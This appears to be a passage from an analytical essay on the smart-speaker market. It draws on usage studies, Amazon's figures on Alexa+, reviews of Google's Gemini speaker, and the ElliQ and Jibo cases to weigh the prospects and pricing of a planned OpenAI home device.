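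People's requests to smart speakers are consistent. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019) analysed about 259,000 commands from the logs of 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Homes, and included interviews with 19 users. The most common commands were for music, searches and controlling connected appliances. In *ESCAPE* (2017), which used a smaller set of Echo recordings, music was the most common request, followed by timers. The timers averaged 13.4 minutes and 87.5% of them were set in the kitchen, so the researchers assumed they were for something in the oven.

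Those logs are from before the current AI models, but the pattern has continued. At a press event in October 2026, an Amazon executive said that customers in Japan had played more than 520 million hours of music through Echo devices in the past year, and that Alexa had carried out over 2.6 billion smart-home actions for them. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), which reports the event, adds that these customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. If those interactions were spread evenly over the three years, home control made up at most about a quarter of the past year's total, since one request can count as several actions, such as switching off several lights.

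Small requests can matter a great deal to a smart speaker's owner. In interviews for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speakers in Saudi homes, one owner used the speaker for reminders to take diabetes medication, another played bedtime stories for a child, and a third had it cool a room in advance. These tasks require a device that is always in the same place and works every time, but not a long conversation or a very clever model. Neither the AI Pin nor the R1 offered that constant presence and reliability.

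### After the first months

Frank Bentley and colleagues published a separate analysis of the 88 Google Homes in 2018. The logs covered an average of 110 days per home, with about seven commands per home each day. People tried new ways of asking, which made their commands longer in some categories, but they explored few new topics. They evidently found some uses early and stuck to them.

*Interacting with Alexa*, the case study of a person with Down syndrome, reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Apart from one interruption, it found no sign that the participant was gradually giving Alexa up. The participant used it most for music, and use peaked in the evening as part of a daily routine. One person's experience cannot establish how many owners lose interest, and people who share their logs with researchers are probably keener than average. But the study is better evidence of a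 lasting habit than anyone has for the AI Pin or the R1.

Buyers who ask OpenAI's speaker for music in the first week may well keep using it for years, but they may also use it only for music and never discover that it can rearrange a trip. OpenAI has a better chance of avoiding this than Amazon had, because many buyers will already be in the habit of asking ChatGPT difficult questions.

### How a popular product lost money

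The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also included Kindle e-readers and Fire TV, so not all of the loss came from Alexa. Amazon had priced Echo speakers low, hoping owners would use them to shop, but *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* explains that they set timers, checked sports scores and played music instead. Amazon pays for the servers that handle a timer request and earns nothing from the request.

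Fortune reported in 2025 that Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, still expected the newer version of Alexa to make money by increasing sales in Amazon's shop, especially of clothes and groceries. Amazon has since introduced advertisements that let people buy something during a conversation with Alexa (*Order a pizza or buy concert tickets*, 2026).

Amazon's own figures suggest that the plan may be starting to work. In July it told investors that people who had tried Alexa+, the version of Alexa that uses large language models, were joining its Prime membership scheme at a nearly 25% higher rate (Amazon, 2026). In October it said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping within a year, and that American users spent 50% more per order than non-users (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). But keen shoppers are more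 likely to try a shopping assistant, so their larger orders don't show that it changed their behaviour. Alexa for Shopping also runs on Amazon's website and in its app, so many of the 400 million may never have spoken to it.

Amazon could sell the Echo at a loss and hope to recover the money through grocery sales. OpenAI has no store, so it would have to make money from the price of the speaker, subscriptions, or a share of sales that other companies agree to give it.

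### Alexa+ and the old habits

Alexa+ is the largest test so far of whether a better model changes what people do with a speaker. Hively (2026) explains in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Prime members get it free on their Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the Alexa app and the web. Other Americans pay a monthly fee on most devices, but in August 2026 Amazon made it free for everyone on compatible Fire TVs in the United States.

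Almost all the numbers on its use come from Amazon.

| Where the figure appears | What changed, compared with the old Alexa |
|---|---|
| Modern Retail, March 2026 | Twice as much conversation, three times as many purchases |
| Quartz, 2026 | More than 2.5 times as much conversation, and three times the purchases on the Echo Show |
| PPC Land, August 2026 | Nearly twice as much conversation on Fire TV |

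An Amazon interviewee told Modern Retail (2026) that use normally levels off after a honeymoon phase, but that use of Alexa+ was still growing every week. If so, Alexa+ has improved on the routine in Bentley's logs. However, if purchases triple while conversations double, each conversation is only 50% more likely to end in a purchase, and Amazon did not give the starting rate, which was presumably low. Quartz also links its purchase figure to the Echo Show, which has a screen where shoppers can see what they are buying. OpenAI's customers would need a phone to do that.

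Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, points out that Amazon published the Fire TV numbers without a time period, a starting population or a method. In the same announcement, Amazon listed weather forecasts, recipes, sports scores, timers and controlling the home among the most popular uses of Alexa+ on television. Better models seem to have led people to talk to their devices more, and perhaps buy more, while still making these simple requests.

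Amazon also reported that viewers chose Alexa's top suggestion over 40% more often than before. This is encouraging for a screenless device, because its owner cannot comfortably listen to a long list. If people increasingly accept the first suggestion on a television that could show twenty, they may also accept one from a speaker that can describe only two or three. However, the original rate is unknown, and choosing a film carries little risk.

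Early independent testing was less flattering. A Fortune (2025) journalist asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly and spent several minutes trying to correct its pace, because each change went too far in the wrong direction. When the journalist expressed surprise at being told to unplug an Echo to fix a problem with Spotify, Alexa+'s answer amounted to "It's your problem not mine". This was in July 2025, during early access, and the software has since had more than a year of updates. The exchange is still a warning for OpenAI, which wants to give its device a personality, because owners will not enjoy a device that answers back when they are trying to fix a problem.

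### Google's speaker for Gemini

Google's Home Speaker, released in June 2026 for its Gemini models, is the product already on sale that most resembles OpenAI's planned device. Professional reviews have been mixed, but much better than the AI Pin's.

Ingraham (2026), in *Google Home Speaker review*, considered the hardware a modest update and thought the main question was whether Gemini was a good assistant for the home. Aly (2026), in *Google Home Speaker (2026) review*, was more enthusiastic, praising the voice controls, the surprisingly punchy sound and the most advanced smart-home features on any speaker under $100. Doud (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, called it "Solid, Dependable, And Slow" in August. So Google, despite having its own models and data centres, had made a speaker that a reviewer found dependable but had still not eliminated the delay that annoyed AI Pin owners.

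The headline of *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI* (Sutrich, 2026) continues "but I'm keeping it for the sound". This is only one reviewer's verdict, but it fits the usage logs well, since most owners want music. That is awkward for OpenAI, because a speaker the size of a hockey puck, about 7.6 centimetres across and 2.5 thick, has little room to move air, which deep bass requires. Buyers who expect a $350 speaker to sound better than a $100 one may be disappointed.

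Google has kept working on the software. In August it improved Spotify, lighting and message broadcasting around the house, but users "still aren’t happy" (Morgan, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*). At the end of November, five months after the release, another round of updates made Gemini easier to talk to and fixed "a big problem" with the speaker (Morgan, 2026, *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to*). OpenAI has less experience with homes than Google and should expect to spend at least as long fixing its device.

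### ElliQ and Jibo

ElliQ, the moving companion for older people, has the most encouraging results. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of residents and reported in 2023 that they interacted with it more than 30 times a day, six days a week. That is over four times the rate in the Google Home logs. Some of the difference must come from ElliQ starting conversations, which prompts people to reply.

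The office also announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". This could mean that 95% of users felt less lonely or that loneliness almost disappeared, and the second would be extraordinary. The results came from people who had agreed to have an ElliQ, with no similar group without one for comparison. People lonely enough to accept a robot may feel better a few months later anyway, or may say they do because they are grateful for a free gift. The heavy use is more convincing than the loneliness figure, because politeness is unlikely to explain talking to a device 30 times a day.

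Even so, ElliQ's users are mostly older people with time for conversation, and they received it for free. A busy parent might find a device that starts conversations several times a day unbearable.

Jibo, a talking home robot, is a cautionary example. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT, offered it to crowdfunding backers in 2014 as a "family robot" that would swivel, recognise faces and tell jokes. Deliveries began in 2017 at a price of $899. By then the Echo had been on general sale for two years, cost far less and did more of what people wanted from a talking device. Jibo's maker laid off most of its staff in 2018 and sold its technology. In 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers would soon shut down, and some owners were upset enough to say goodbye to them.

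Jibo's movement made people fond of it, and OpenAI presumably hopes movement will do the same for its own device. But this fondness did not bring Jibo enough customers, because people decide whether to buy a gadget before they can grow fond of it. OpenAI's speaker should cost less than half as much as Jibo did and hold a conversation much better, but like Jibo, it will compete with cheaper speakers that play music and turn off the lights.

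### What $300 would have to buy

Engadget's *Everything announced at Amazon's fall hardware event* lists launch prices of $100 for the Echo Dot Max and $220 for the larger Echo Studio. At $350, OpenAI's device would cost $250 more than the Dot Max. Spread over three years, the difference is about 23 cents a day, or three cents for each of the seven daily requests a typical Google Home received. That is a small sum, but no sensible buyer will pay it for a timer that works the same on the cheaper speaker.

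Comparing OpenAI's device with a new Echo also makes OpenAI's position look better than it is, because many households already own an Echo. Amazon sent Alexa+ to eligible Fire TVs automatically, and Google updates Gemini on its older Nest devices as well as on the new speaker. Households with these devices can try a much better assistant at no extra cost, while OpenAI has to persuade them to replace a working speaker or find room for another.

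A better language model is therefore a weak reason to charge more, since rivals can quickly install one too. Amazon uses Anthropic's Claude and other models in Alexa+, and its cloud service offers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to business customers. Rivals can add an agent that books taxis just as easily. According to Fortune, Panay said in 2025 that Alexa+ could already reserve restaurant tables and order an Uber, and that it had more than 150 partners. Rabbit launched with four partners.

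The Echo Dot has no camera, and a software update cannot add one. OpenAI could best justify its device's price by offering something useful that depends on seeing the room, such as noticing a pan boiling over or helping with a repair while the owner has both hands inside the dishwasher. The device would need to do this often enough for people to miss it when the speaker is off. This advantage is limited because Amazon's Echo Show has a camera and a screen. The camera is also what most repels some potential customers, judging by the MacRumors readers who said they would not allow one from OpenAI in their homes.

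### The case for subscriptions

The best reason to think OpenAI can avoid Amazon's losses is that people already pay for its assistant. Amazon built Alexa first and then looked for a way to earn money from it. OpenAI can sell a speaker to subscribers who already know what ChatGPT does for them, and it doesn't need them to buy groceries through the speaker to make money. If the speaker leads someone to keep a $20-a-month subscription for an extra year, OpenAI takes in another $240, which may well be more than it earns on the hardware.

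However, only the extra months of subscription count, so a subscriber who would have stayed with ChatGPT on a phone adds nothing by also using it in the kitchen. Google's speaker also shows that buyers resent paying twice. Critics liked its live conversation feature, Gemini Live, best, but it requires a subscription. Stuff's *Google's new Home Speaker is fine* (2026) complains in its headline that "the smartest bit needs you to subscribe". The speaker costs $100, and the objection would be stronger at $350.

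Subscriptions also bring back the problem of what people ask for. At the prices OpenAI charges other companies for GPT-Live-1, an owner who made seven 15-second requests a day would use only about $2.60 worth a month, but could get almost the same service free from an Echo. Owners who talk to the speaker for half an hour every day have the best reason to subscribe, but at the same prices they would use more than twice what a $20 subscription brings in. Amazon didn't have this problem with the old Alexa, because hardly anyone wanted to talk to it for that long. OpenAI's costs will probably fall, so it may still be able to serve these owners at a profit.
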